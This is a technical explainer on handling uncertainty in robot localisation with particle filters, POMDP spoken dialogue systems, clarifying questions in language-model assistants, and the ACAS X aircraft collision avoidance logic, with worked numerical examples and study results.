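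A particle filter can lose the correct hypothesis even when the evidence favours no hypothesis over another. Suppose a building has two identical corridors, with 100 particles split evenly between them and sensor readings that fit both equally well. Each resampling is a random draw, so the split drifts, perhaps to 46 and 54 the first time. Once a corridor has no particles left, it cannot regain any. A corridor loses all its particles after about 140 resamplings on average, or about 1,400 with 1,000 particles. The filter then treats the other corridor as certain, and is wrong half the time. Engineers slow the drift by resampling less often.

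A more accurate sensor can make particle deprivation worse. Thrun and colleagues simulated a robot driving in a circle and using its camera to locate an object. With 1,000 particles, the particle filter worked best when the sensor noise was 10% to 20%. At 1% noise, its average error after 100 steps was 238 cm, although an ideal estimator with a noise-free sensor would have been off by about 20 cm. When readings are very precise, only particles almost exactly in the right place receive much weight, and often there are none. In one failed run, the surviving particles all gathered at the centre of the circle, a blind spot for the camera, and the final error was 394 cm.

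Overstating the sensor's noise reduces the problem, much as overstating a disturbance made the controller safer in Doyle's system, but it also throws away information from the sensor.

### The kidnapped robot

The hardest test of recovery is the "kidnapped robot" problem, in which someone carries a robot to a new place without updating its position estimate. The robot's belief starts out concentrated on the wrong place, which is worse than starting with no information. A basic particle filter usually can't recover, because it has no particles near the new position.

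*Probabilistic Robotics* (Thrun, 2005) presents adding some particles at random positions as the standard way for a particle filter to recover from failure. In effect, this changes the transition model so that the robot may jump anywhere. Adding many random particles all the time would waste computation and blur the estimate, so augmented localisation adds them only when the sensor readings start to fit the estimate badly.

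It does this by tracking the average weight of the particles, *w*_avg, which is high when the readings match what the particles predict. Pseudocode in *Monte Carlo Localization*, a set of online notes, keeps two running averages of this figure:

$$w_{\text{slow}} \leftarrow w_{\text{slow}} + \alpha_{\text{slow}}\,(w_{\text{avg}} - w_{\text{slow}})$$

$$w_{\text{fast}} \leftarrow w_{\text{fast}} + \alpha_{\text{fast}}\,(w_{\text{avg}} - w_{\text{fast}})$$

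The rate *α*_fast is larger than *α*_slow, so *w*_fast follows recent readings while *w*_slow reflects how well readings have fitted over a long period. During resampling, the program makes each new particle a random one with probability

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{w_{\text{fast}}}{w_{\text{slow}}}\right)$$

Suppose the fast and slow averages have both settled at 0.6, with rates of 0.1 and 0.001. Someone then moves the robot, and the average weight drops to 0.1. After one reading, 8% of the new particles are random. This rises to 54% after ten readings and 79% after thirty. A passer-by who spoils a single reading therefore causes little disruption, but if the mismatch lasts, most of the new particles are placed at random to search for the robot's position.

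The comparison can't detect a move to a corridor that looks the same as the old one, because the weights stay high. A crowd blocking the sensors can also trigger random particles when the robot isn't lost. The response also fades over time. If the robot in the example were still lost after 5,000 readings, *w*_slow would have fallen almost to the level of *w*_fast, and only about 3% of new particles would be random.

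Searching with random particles is also inefficient. In a hall 30 m square, the chance that one lands within half a metre and 10 degrees of the robot's true position and direction is about 1 in 20,000. With 500 random particles per reading, the filter would need about 40 readings to produce one good guess.

Thrun and colleagues therefore used the latest sensor reading to choose where to put the new particles. Their method, Mixture-MCL, generates a fixed share of the particles, 10% in their simulations, at positions that would explain the reading, then weights them by how well they agree with the previous belief. This requires a way to work backwards from a reading to likely positions, which the researchers had to learn from data for laser scans. Generating every particle this way gave poor results, because a single false reading put nearly all of them in the wrong place. *Sensor Resetting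 Localization for Poorly Modelled Mobile Robots* (2000) describes a similar method that adds particles based on the sensors only when the robot is lost. Sony's legged robots used it at the 1999 RoboCup football competition.

Three experiments by Thrun and colleagues compared how well the basic filter, a filter with random particles and Mixture-MCL recovered. The second filter used a fixed share of random particles, so the experiments do not measure the benefit of adjusting that share with the two running averages.

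- In 1,000 simulated runs, the researchers moved the robot to a random place at step 100. The basic filter never recovered. The one with random particles did, and Mixture-MCL recovered fastest, even though the researchers had tuned the share of random particles beforehand.
- They replayed laser data from Minerva and inserted errors into the wheel measurements that made the robot lose its position about once every 100 m. Mixture-MCL reduced the share of time for which the estimate was more than 2 m off by up to 70% compared with the basic filter, and by 32% compared with a filter that had 5% random particles.
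- A log from Minerva's ceiling camera contained a real failure. About 630 seconds into a run of some 4,000 seconds, an error in the wheel measurements, which nobody could explain, threw off the position. The basic filter never recovered, while both of the others did so quickly. The images were poor because visitors often covered the camera with their hands or put dirt on the lens.

The camera result comes from a single run, but it shows that such failures occur without an experimenter causing them. Thrun and colleagues still call adding random particles mathematically questionable, because the particles no longer represent the belief that follows from the filter's models. A designer who adds random particles accepts a less accurate belief so that the robot can recover.

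### Crowds and the independence assumption

RHINO's program, like most localisers, treated sensor readings as independent of one another once the robot's position was given, which let it multiply their probabilities together. The assumption fails when a visitor stands in front of the robot and blocks many laser beams at once. If 30 blocked beams each favour a wrong position by 1.2 to 1, the program multiplies these ratios and favours that position by about 237 to 1, even though a single visitor caused all 30 readings.

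Fox and colleagues replayed 4.8 hours of laser data that RHINO had recorded at the museum's busiest times. For long periods, people had corrupted more than half of the readings. The basic grid method lost the robot's position 26.8% of the time, counting the position as lost when the estimate was more than 45 cm off for at least 20 seconds. On a two-hour log recorded while the museum was closed, it lost the position 1.6% of the time. The sensor model already allowed for unmapped obstacles, but only at an average rate, which was too low for a dense crowd.

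The program could in principle have included the visitors' positions in the hidden state. This would have restored independence, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of people. Instead, the researchers tried discarding suspect readings by one of two rules:

- The entropy filter discards any reading that would make the belief less certain. (Entropy is a measure of how spread out a belief is.) RHINO used this rule in the museum.
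- The distance filter discards any reading that is almost certainly shorter than the map predicts, since people in front of a wall make distances look shorter. The researchers developed it for Minerva after studying RHINO's collision.

On the crowded log, both rules cut the time the robot spent lost to about 1%. The researchers then tested recovery by altering the logs so that the robot in effect jumped. At random moments, on average once every 200 m, they turned it by roughly 180 degrees and shifted it by up to about a metre. They made 20 altered versions of each log, with more than 50 jumps per log in total.

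| Rule for discarding readings | Average time to recover, quiet log | Average time to recover, crowded log | Time lost, quiet log | Time lost, crowded log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 237 s | 269 s | 10.2% | 39.5% |
| Entropy filter | 1,779 s | 1,310 s | 45.6% | 72.8% |
| Distance filter | 188 s | 235 s | 6.8% | 7.8% |

Without either filter, the grid method recovers in about four minutes, because every cell keeps some probability and the true cell's probability can rise again. With the entropy filter, recovery takes more than 20 minutes on average, because the filter accepts only readings that confirm the robot's belief about where it is. When that belief is wrong, the filter discards the readings that would correct it. The distance filter also uses the belief to select readings, but it keeps those that are longer than expected. Visitors who block the laser can only shorten a reading,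 so a longer one is good evidence that the robot is somewhere else.

In ordinary driving the two filters had seemed almost equally good. Only the recovery test revealed the difference.

### Taking the long way round

A robot can also use its belief to avoid getting lost. Ships without satellite navigation often stayed near the coast, where sailors could use landmarks to find their position. Roy and Thrun's *Coastal Navigation with Mobile Robots* applies the same idea to robots in large open halls. In the middle of such a hall, the walls may be out of the laser's range, so errors in tracking position from the wheels accumulate.

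Suppose a robot's goal is 30 m away across an open floor, and each metre of driving without a landmark adds 0.04 m² to the variance of its position along one direction. When it arrives, the standard deviation is 1.1 m, and the robot has a 64% chance of being within a metre of its goal in that direction. A 42 m route along the walls might let it fix its position to within about 10 cm when it still has 5 m to go. The standard deviation on arrival would then be 0.46 m, and the chance of being within a metre would rise to 97%. A planner that receives only the estimated position can't account for this improvement, so it would treat the extra 12 m as wasted driving.

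Exact planning over beliefs takes too much computation for a robot with millions of possible states, so Roy and Thrun add only one number, the entropy of the robot's belief, to its position and direction. Their program calculates in advance how certain the robot is likely to be after sensing at each place on the map. It then searches for a short route that keeps the entropy at the goal low.

On the map of Minerva's museum, a conventional planner sent the robot straight towards the goal. The coastal planner first took it to an obstacle, where it could work out its position, and then on to the goal. Roy and Thrun plot the robot's average entropy at the goal against the range of its laser. Entropy was lower with the coastal planner at every range, and much lower at short range, where localisation was hardest. Entropy measures the robot's own uncertainty about its position, and they give no figures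 for how often it reached the right place. *Coastal Navigation* (Roy, Burgard and colleagues, 1999) reports that a related method, which also took account of where crowds gathered, guided Minerva in the museum for two weeks.

Entropy fully describes a belief only if the belief is a bell curve, with a single peak. Roy and Thrun acknowledge that this assumption generally fails for localisation, where beliefs often have several peaks, but they found it good enough for planning. Minerva could therefore use a detailed belief to find its position and a one-number summary to choose its route.

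### Why mapping systems usually keep one estimate

The number of particles a filter needs rises steeply with the number of quantities it estimates. Placing one particle every half metre and every 10 degrees in a hall 30 m square takes about 130,000 particles. For a drone that can tilt in any direction, in the same hall with a 3 m ceiling, the same spacing takes about 500 million. A particle filter rarely has to cover the whole space evenly, but it needs nearly even coverage when the robot could be anywhere.

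A robot without a map must estimate the map as well as its own position, a task called simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM. A lecture in Cornell's *Fast Robots 2026* course uses the example of a small map of 100 by 100 cells, each either occupied or empty. That gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible maps, a number with more than 3,000 digits, before counting the robot's possible positions.

Most current SLAM systems therefore keep one optimised estimate. They store the robot's past positions and the measurements that link them, and search for the path and map that best fit those measurements. The most harmful measurements are false matches, in which the software mistakes one corridor for another that looks the same and distorts the map by joining them. To limit the damage, the software checks whether matches agree with one another and caps the penalty for disagreeing with any single measurement.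 For example, if nine measurements put a robot at 0 m and a false match puts it at 20 m, minimising the squared errors gives an estimate of 2 m. If the penalty stops growing once an error exceeds 1 m, the best estimate is 0 m.

This works well when most of the measurements are right, which is common with modern lasers and cameras. Keeping the old measurements also helps with recovery, since the software can reverse an earlier decision by solving the problem again. But if five measurements say 0 m and five say 20 m, the optimiser still passes one answer to the next stage, with no indication that another was equally good. Some systems wait instead of guessing. ORB-SLAM3, an open-source program for cameras, starts a new map when it loses its position and joins the two maps only after recognising a place that appears in both.

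When a robot already has a map, only its position and direction are unknown, and it is computationally feasible to keep several hypotheses about them. The Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used set of open-source robotics software, includes a particle filter called amcl that does this. The amcl documentation (Gerkey, 2019) lists both *w*_fast and *w*_slow among the stored variables. Their averaging rates are zero by default, so the filter adds no random particles until an engineer raises them.

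## Telephone dialogue systems that mishear their callers

In 2000 Nicholas Roy and Sebastian Thrun, who had planned Minerva's routes, worked with Joelle Pineau to apply POMDPs to conversation. In *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2013), Young, Gašić and colleagues write that they believe this was the first use of a POMDP in a spoken dialogue system, a program that answers callers by voice. The hidden state is what the caller wants, and the sensor is a speech recogniser. In 2013, recognisers still got 15% to 30% of words wrong in many real settings, such as cars and public spaces.

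Commercial systems of the time worked in stages. The recogniser turned sound into words, a second program turned the words into a request such as "flight to Boston", and a dialogue manager chose the reply by following a hand-written flow chart. The manager usually considered only the recogniser's top guess. *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010) reproduces a call that shows the danger of relying on one guess. A travel system asked for the caller's full name, and the recogniser returned "Athens in Akron". The system asked whether the caller meant the Athens in Georgia or the one in Greece, and repeated the question when the caller said "neither". The caller then said "Georgia", the system began planning a flight from Athens, and the caller had to start over.

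Designers tried to catch such errors by rejecting any guess whose confidence score from the recogniser fell below a threshold. Williams shows that every threshold accepts some errors and rejects some correct guesses. Recognisers could also return a ranked list of guesses. When the top guess was wrong, the right one was further down the list about half the time, so a dialogue manager that used only the top guess lost that information.

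### One exchange in numbers

Suppose a travel line covers 100 cities, all equally likely, and the caller wants Boston. The system asks for the city twice. The first list has Austin at 0.5 and Boston at 0.3, and the second has Houston at 0.5 and Boston at 0.3. Each list spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the other 98 cities, at about 0.002 each.

These scores give the probability of each city given the recogniser's output, *P*(*u* | *o*), while the Bayes filter needs the probability of the output given the city, *P*(*o* | *u*). Williams connects them with Bayes' rule:

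$$P(o \mid u) = \frac{P(u \mid o)\,P(o)}{P(u)} \propto P(u \mid o)$$

Because all the answers are equally common here, the filter can multiply the scores from the two lists and divide by the total.

| City | First list | Second list | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.974 |
| Austin | 0.500 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| Houston | 0.002 | 0.500 | 0.011 |
| The other 97 together | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.004 |

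Boston tops neither list, but it is the only city plausible on both. A system that keeps only the latest top guess goes from Austin to Houston and never considers Boston. If its threshold is above 0.5, it rejects both guesses and asks a third time, keeping nothing from the first two answers.

The multiplication is valid only if the recogniser's errors are independent, but a caller's accent or a bad line may cause the same error every time. If both lists had put Austin at 0.5 and Boston at 0.3, the belief in Austin would have risen to 0.73, and after four such lists to 0.89. A caller who kept repeating the right city would then have made the system more confident of the wrong one. The museum robots had the same problem when one visitor blocked many laser beams.

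### Acting, confirming or asking again

In an example Williams describes, the system gains 10 points for issuing the right ticket, loses 10 for issuing the wrong one and loses 1 for each question it asks. If the most likely city has probability *p*, issuing a ticket for it earns 20*p* − 10 points on average. When Boston has a probability of 0.974, that is about 9.5 points. Asking a question first would earn at most 9, even if the answer removed all doubt, so the system should issue the ticket. If the probability were below 0.95, a question might be worth asking.

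After the first list alone, a ticket to Austin is worth nothing on average. The system could instead ask, "Austin, is that right?" Suppose the recogniser gets a yes or no right 92% of the time, roughly the accuracy that Williams reports for yes/no questions in a commercial AT&T system. If it returns "no", the filter multiplies Austin's probability by 0.08 and every other city's by 0.92:

$$P(\text{Austin}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.08}{0.5 \times 0.08 + 0.5 \times 0.92} = 0.08, \qquad P(\text{Boston}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.92}{0.5} = 0.55$$

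Boston is now the leading hypothesis, even though the caller has not repeated the name. If the system asks about Boston and the recogniser returns "yes", Boston rises to 0.93. Austin keeps a small probability throughout because the recogniser may have misheard the "no". The ordinary update therefore corrects the early error, so the designer does not need to write a separate recovery routine.

Confirming Austin is worth at least 3.7 points, even if the system must issue a ticket straight after the answer. Asking for the city again could provide evidence about all 100 cities, but the answer is harder to recognise. Recognition accuracy in the AT&T figures was 77.6% for city and state names and 92.1% for yes and no. The better question depends on how the system's belief is spread across the cities. A confirmation is useful when one city leads, but provides little evidence when dozens are about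 equally likely.

### Making the belief small enough

In 2007 Williams and Steve Young published a general model that divides the hidden state into three parts. These are the caller's goal *g*, what the caller actually said last, *u*, and the history of the conversation so far, *h*. After the system takes action *a* and receives the recogniser's output *o*, the belief becomes

$$b'(g',u',h') = \eta\, P(o \mid u') \sum_{g,h} P(g' \mid g,h,a)\, P(u' \mid g',h,a)\, P(h' \mid u',g',h,a)\, b(g,h)$$

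The constant *η* makes the probabilities sum to 1. The first probability models the recogniser's errors, and the others model changes of goal, the caller's likely replies and updates to the history. The model of replies gives more weight to interpretations that fit the question. In the call about Athens, it would have given little weight to a city as the answer to a request for a name.

Williams describes a toy version with three cities that already has 1,944 states. A real task with four items to fill in, each with 1,000 possible values, has 10¹² possible goals, and a direct update would take about 10⁴⁸ steps. Researchers at Cambridge built two systems that avoid this:

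- The Hidden Information State system (HIS) starts with all goals in one group and splits the group only when something in the conversation distinguishes between them. In a similar voice dialler, the name "Jason" splits the directory into people called Jason and everyone else. The system merges unlikely groups again to limit their number.
- The Bayesian Update of Dialogue State system (BUDS) factors the goal into items such as type of venue, food and area. This lets each item change separately but loses some of the connections between them, such as the fact that restaurants cluster in the town centre.

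Both systems also needed a simpler way to choose actions. HIS reduced its belief to the probabilities of the two leading hypotheses and a few facts about the conversation. A trained policy used this summary to choose a general action, such as "confirm", and hand-written rules filled in the details.

### What happened as recognition got worse

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment with simulated callers in *Bayesian update of dialogue state* (Thomson and Young, 2010), which Young and colleagues reproduce. It compared BUDS with a hand-written manager that used only the top guess. The simulation varied the share of wrong items reaching the manager from 0% to 50%, with 5,000 conversations at each point. A successful conversation earned 20 points, minus its length. At low error rates the systems did equally well, because the top guess was nearly always right and the belief added little.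 At high error rates BUDS did clearly better, even with hand-written rules for choosing actions, and a trained policy improved it further.

Gašić, Keizer and colleagues (2008), in *Training and Evaluation of the HIS POMDP Dialogue System in Noise*, tested HIS on people. They asked 36 volunteers to find hotels, bars and restaurants in an imaginary town, with three levels of background noise. Four systems handled 108 conversations each:

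| What the system kept | How it chose actions | Tasks fully completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | Hand-written rules | 64.8% | 5.9 |
| One state | Trained policy | 65.7% | 6.2 |
| Belief (HIS) | Hand-written rules | 63.9% | 8.6 |
| Belief (HIS) | Trained policy | 78.7% | 6.4 |

With hand-written rules, the belief state did not help people complete tasks, and conversations took longer. It helped only when the policy had been trained to use it. The trained HIS system's lead of 13 points over the trained single-state system is about twice its standard error, which is fairly good but not overwhelming evidence. The trial can't show whether the lead grew with noise. Gašić and colleagues wanted to plot success against noise but estimated that they would need at least ten times as much data, and the trial had already taken about 30 working days.

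A larger test, the Spoken Dialog Challenge in 2010, used real callers to a Carnegie Mellon University line that gave out automated Pittsburgh bus times when the transport authority's call centre was closed. Research teams supplied their own systems, and speech researchers tested them before the systems took calls from the public. Black, Burger and colleagues (2011) report the results in *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010* without naming the teams, but Young and colleagues identify SYS1 as the hand-written baseline and SYS3 and SYS4 as POMDP systems.

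| System | Word errors, researchers | Task completion, researchers | Word errors, public | Task completion, public | Public calls analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYS1 | 38.4% | 64.9% | 43.8% | 60.3% | 633 |
| SYS3 | 27.9% | 89.4% | 42.5% | 64.6% | 430 |
| SYS4 | 27.5% | 74.6% | 35.7% | 71.9% | 670 |

When the researchers were the callers, SYS3 led the baseline by 24.5 points. Thomson, Yu and colleagues report the same figure for Cambridge's system in *Bayesian Dialogue System for the Let's Go Spoken Dialogue Challenge*, so SYS3 was probably that system. When the public called, SYS3's lead shrank to 4.3 points, which could easily be chance. SYS4 led by 11.6 points, too large a lead to put down to chance.

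These totals can't show how much the belief contributed, because each system had its own recogniser and style of questioning. SYS4 asked for one piece of information at a time, and Black and colleagues think this probably helped its recogniser. Comparing calls with similar error rates is fairer. Black and colleagues fitted a curve of success against word errors for each system. Young and colleagues read these curves as showing the baseline slightly ahead when there were few errors and both POMDP systems ahead when there were many, which agrees with the simulations. But Black and colleagues stress how similar the relationship between errors and success was in all three systems. The live calls therefore support a gap at high error rates, but measure it less cleanly than the simulations do.

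### Why researchers moved on

POMDP dialogue systems were hard to build because designers had to specify how callers behave, how their goals change and how to summarise the belief, and then redo much of this for each new task. Training also took more conversations than real callers could supply, and the HIS policy in the 2008 trial needed about 100,000 simulated ones. A policy trained this way may rely on patterns in the simulated conversations that don't occur in real ones. Training with real callers requires a reliable way to tell whether a call succeeded, but Young and colleagues point out that many callers say they got what they wanted just to be polite.

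In 2013, Williams and three colleagues launched the Dialog State Tracking Challenge, which made the problem easier to study by separating belief tracking from the choice of actions. Every team received the same recorded calls to the Pittsburgh bus line. At each turn, a team's tracker had to assign probabilities to what the caller might want. A second challenge, in 2014, used calls about restaurants.

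The organisers scored both the top answer and the probabilities. One measure in the second challenge, called L2, was the two-term Brier score. Suppose one tracker gives the right restaurant a probability of 0.51 and a wrong one 0.49, while another tracker gives them 0.97 and 0.03. Both count as correct by top-answer accuracy, but their Brier scores are 0.48 and 0.002. The trackers could not affect the recorded calls, because another system had already chosen the questions. The challenges could therefore show that one belief was more accurate than another, but not that it led to better questions or more successful calls.

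The shared data also suited neural networks. In 2014 Matthew Henderson, Blaise Thomson and Steve Young entered a network that learned to update its probabilities directly from the recogniser's output, without hand-built models of the caller. The network still produced an explicit belief, but later benchmarks gave researchers less reason to keep one. MultiWOZ, released in 2018, contains about 10,000 written conversations, so there is no recogniser to produce a ranked list. Its main measure, joint goal accuracy, counts a turn as correct only if the tracker's single answer is right for every item, so reporting uncertainty does not improve a tracker's score.

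Speech recognition was also improving, so the high error rates at which belief states had helped most became less common. Language models then replaced much of the rest of the dialogue system. They read the whole conversation and write a reply, usually without a separate tracker or a stored distribution over what the user wants.

### Clarifying questions in language-model assistants

A system that recognizes every word correctly may still need to ask questions, because the request itself can be ambiguous. "Book me a table for Friday" leaves out the time and the number of people. A POMDP system would weigh the expected benefit of asking against the penalty for an extra turn. A language-model assistant has no such calculation unless someone adds one, so whether it asks depends mostly on its training.

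Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, compared conversations between people with conversations between people and language models. The models were about a third as likely as people to start a clarification.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into parts, and a simulated user revealed one part per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received the complete instruction at the start. Most of the loss disappeared when the models received all the parts in one message, so dividing the instruction into parts was not the main cause. The models tended to fill in missing details with assumptions, attempt a full answer too early and then rely on that answer when later messages contradicted it. A dialogue manager that stores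 only its top guess makes a similar error, although these models still had access to every earlier message.

Training may encourage this behaviour. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point out that the people who rate replies for training usually judge only the next reply, so a direct answer based on a guess can look better than a question. When they had raters judge each reply by where the conversation went next, the resulting models were better at giving each user an answer that fitted what the user meant. All three studies tested models that have since been replaced, so their figures may not hold for the assistants of late 2026.

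## Aircraft collision avoidance: from TCAS to ACAS X

A collision avoidance system on an airliner has less than a minute to tell the pilots to climb, descend or carry on. It can't ask for clarification, as a telephone system can when a caller's request is unclear. Its sensors locate the other aircraft imperfectly, and neither crew's next action is certain.

All large passenger and cargo aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) traces it to a series of disasters. Collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 killed 226 people in total and persuaded the US Congress that aircraft needed a safety net on board. All three authors worked at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which helped to develop TCAS and then designed the logic of its intended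 successor, ACAS X, for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). TCAS extrapolates in straight lines and applies rules, whereas ACAS X maintains a belief state and uses it to look up costs in a table.

### How TCAS decides

TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates their range, bearing and altitude from the replies. It then divides the range by the closing speed to get the time to closest approach (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010, *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*).

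Suppose another aircraft, the intruder, is 5 nautical miles away and closing at 600 knots, so it will arrive in 30 seconds. It is 1,000 ft above and descending at 1,500 ft per minute. If neither aircraft changes course, the intruder will be only 250 ft above when they meet. If this is below the threshold, TCAS compares a climb with a descent. It assumes that the pilots respond after 5 seconds and accelerate at a quarter of *g* until they reach 1,500 ft per minute. A descent would leave 836 ft between the aircraft, while a climb would cross the intruder's altitude and leave 336 ft. TCAS therefore chooses a descent, and then the gentlest rate that gives enough separation. Its instruction to the pilots is called a resolution advisory.

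The calculation does not account for the intruder possibly levelling off 500 ft above. Yet 51% of the advisories that Lincoln Laboratory recorded in the United States over several years involved aircraft whose pilots were keeping 500 ft apart by eye. TCAS's designers added many special rules to deal with sensor errors and unexpected behaviour. According to Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, by 2010 engineers no longer knew the reasons for some of these rules, and changing one part of the logic could have unexpected effects elsewhere.

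### Computing the table

The designers of ACAS X instead supply a model of how aircraft move and a penalty for each unwanted event, and a computer works out the best action for every situation in advance. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) describes an early version in which the penalty is 1 for a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. Issuing an advisory adds a penalty of 0.01, reversing its direction another 0.01, and strengthening it 0.009. With these penalties, the designers would accept up to 100 alerts to prevent one near mid-air collision. They chose the numbers somewhat arbitrarily, and adjusting them changes how readily the system alerts.

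The basic version describes a situation by five quantities: the relative altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time to closest approach, and the current advisory together with the pilot's progress in responding to it. The designers divide these into 21, 21, 21, 41 and 23 values, which gives about 8.7 million combinations, or states.

The computer fills in the table by dynamic programming, working backwards from the moment of closest approach. A much smaller example divides relative altitude into boxes. At closest approach, the middle box means a collision and has a penalty of 1, while every other box has a penalty of 0. In the second before closest approach, an aircraft without an advisory stays in its box with probability 0.5 and moves one box up or down with probability 0.25 each. An aircraft with a climb advisory moves up one box with probability 0.8, moves up two boxes with probability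 0.1, and stays in its box with probability 0.1. Each second of alerting adds a penalty of 0.01.

From the middle box, doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.5. Climbing costs 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.11, and descending costs the same, so the computer stores 0.11 for that box. From the box above, climbing cannot lead to a collision and costs only 0.01. From two boxes above, doing nothing costs 0. The computer then steps back another second and uses these stored figures. Climbing from the middle box now costs

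$$0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.11 + 0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.029$$

At each step the computer uses only the column of costs it has just finished, yet the result accounts for every possible path and its probability. The real problem had up to 10 million states, and Kochenderfer and colleagues report that it has more paths than there are particles in the universe. The calculation took about 10 minutes on one thread of a desktop computer in 2012, and the table took up about 300 MB.

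The table would be much larger if it also covered every horizontal position and speed. But the advisories only tell pilots to climb or descend, so horizontal motion matters only because it determines how soon the aircraft will be close. So Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos store one table of vertical costs for each possible time, and a separate table with the probability of each time. The aircraft's computer multiplies each cost by the probability of its time and adds the results. This reduces the storage from more than 1 TB to 500 MB.

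### Using the belief to read the table

The table gives the cost of each action in each state, but the system does not know exactly which state it is in. The sensor that Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos model has a typical bearing error of 10 degrees, which at 3 nautical miles would misplace the intruder by more than 3,000 ft sideways. Once a second, the system uses the latest measurements to update its belief and then chooses the action with the lowest average cost:

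$$\pi(b) = \arg\min_a \sum_s b(s)\, J_{\text{MDP}}(s, a)$$

Here *b*(*s*) is the probability of state *s*, and *J*_MDP(*s*, *a*) is the table's cost for action *a* in that state. For each action, the method weights the cost in each state by that state's probability, adds the results, and chooses the action with the lowest total. This method is called QMDP. *Q* is the usual symbol for the value of an action in a state, and an MDP (Markov decision process) is a POMDP whose state is visible.

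Suppose the system gives an 80% chance that the intruder will pass clear and a 20% chance that it is on a collision course just below. With some illustrative costs:

| Action now | Cost if the intruder is clear | Cost if it is on a collision course | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advisory | 0.000 | 0.160 | 0.0320 |
| "Do not descend" | 0.004 | 0.050 | 0.0132 |
| "Climb" | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.0160 |

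A system that acts on the most likely state issues no advisory, while QMDP hedges by choosing "Do not descend". The aircraft's computer needs only a few multiplications to make this choice because all the planning was done on the ground. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos report that their software makes a decision in less than a millisecond, whereas exact planning over beliefs is usually infeasible.

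In their version, a Kalman filter for nonlinear motion produces weighted samples of the intruder's horizontal position and speed, where the errors were large. A discrete filter tracks whether the pilot is following the advisory. For the intruder's altitude and vertical speed, the program keeps only the single most probable values. The altitude reports came in steps of 25 ft, and the researchers expected the remaining uncertainty to be too small to justify the extra computation of tracking a full distribution.

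### What QMDP cannot do

The table's costs assume that the state is fully observable. QMDP therefore treats all uncertainty as if it will disappear after the next action, whatever that action is, so it never chooses an action to gain information.

The tiger problem shows how this can go wrong. Listening loses 1 point and opening a door known to be safe earns 10, so QMDP values listening at 9. If the agent can also stand still, which loses 0.5 points and reveals nothing, QMDP values that at 9.5, because it assumes the tiger's position will be known after either action. An agent that starts at 50:50 will therefore stand still for ever, since it never gets the information that would change its choice.

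Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos expected the method to work well for airliners because the choice of advisory has little effect on what the sensors detect. The next radio reply arrives whether or not the aircraft climbs. This assumption is less reliable for an unmanned aircraft that relies on a camera, since a turn can bring an intruder into view or hide it.

Some of the same researchers tried full POMDP planners for collision avoidance. *Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance Using Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2009) formulated the problem in terms of beliefs from the start. In related work, Temizer, Kochenderfer and Kaelbling used general-purpose solvers to generate avoidance strategies for four kinds of sensor, balancing the risk of collision against departures from the flight plan. They used a POMDP when a sensor's position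 measurements were uncertain or its field of view was limited, and an MDP otherwise. Their experiments supported the approach, but ACAS X used a method that needed less computation, with tables that a computer could prepare in minutes.

### Waiting to see who ends up above

When researchers plotted the best action for two aircraft in level flight, they found a notch in the region where the table gives an alert. If the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and there is still plenty of time, the best action is to wait, even though it would be to alert if one aircraft were somewhat higher. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that this surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, since TCAS has no such delay.

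A simplified calculation shows why waiting can be better. Suppose both aircraft are at the same altitude, and in ten seconds the intruder will have drifted above or below, with equal probability. An advisory carries a penalty of 0.01, whether the system issues it now or later, and a reversal adds another 0.01. Assume that waiting and then issuing the right advisory leaves a 0.5% risk of collision because the maneuver starts later. Assume also that issuing an advisory now leaves no risk if the direction is right and a 2% risk if the system has to reverse it.

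- Waiting costs 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015.
- Ordering a climb now costs 0.01 + 0.5 × (0.01 + 0.02) = 0.025, because half the time the climb turns out to be in the wrong direction.

If the intruder is already lower, so that a climb has only a 5% chance of being wrong, ordering the climb now has an expected penalty of 0.0115 and is better than waiting. With these numbers, the system should wait whenever the chance of choosing the wrong direction is more than one in six. The case for waiting is stronger if the aircraft may drift far enough apart to need no advisory.

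This delay comes from uncertainty about how the aircraft will move, not about where they are now. The calculation treats both positions as known exactly, and Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos found the notch in a version of their model with perfect sensors. The costs in the table already account for uncertainty about future motion, while the belief handles errors in the present measurements. QMDP can therefore delay even though it assigns no value to gathering information, because waiting is enough to reveal which aircraft will be higher.

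One simulated encounter shows how TCAS and the new logic differ. Four seconds into the encounter, the equipped aircraft was 324 ft above an intruder, and TCAS ordered it to climb. The intruder was climbing too, and ten seconds later the gap had shrunk to 141 ft, so TCAS reversed the order to a descent. The intruder then levelled off and began to descend, and the aircraft passed 94 ft apart vertically. The new logic issued no order until 15 seconds into the encounter, when a descent had an expected cost of 0.012, compared with 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for a climb. It then ordered a descent and strengthened the order at 23 seconds, and the aircraft passed 396 ft apart.

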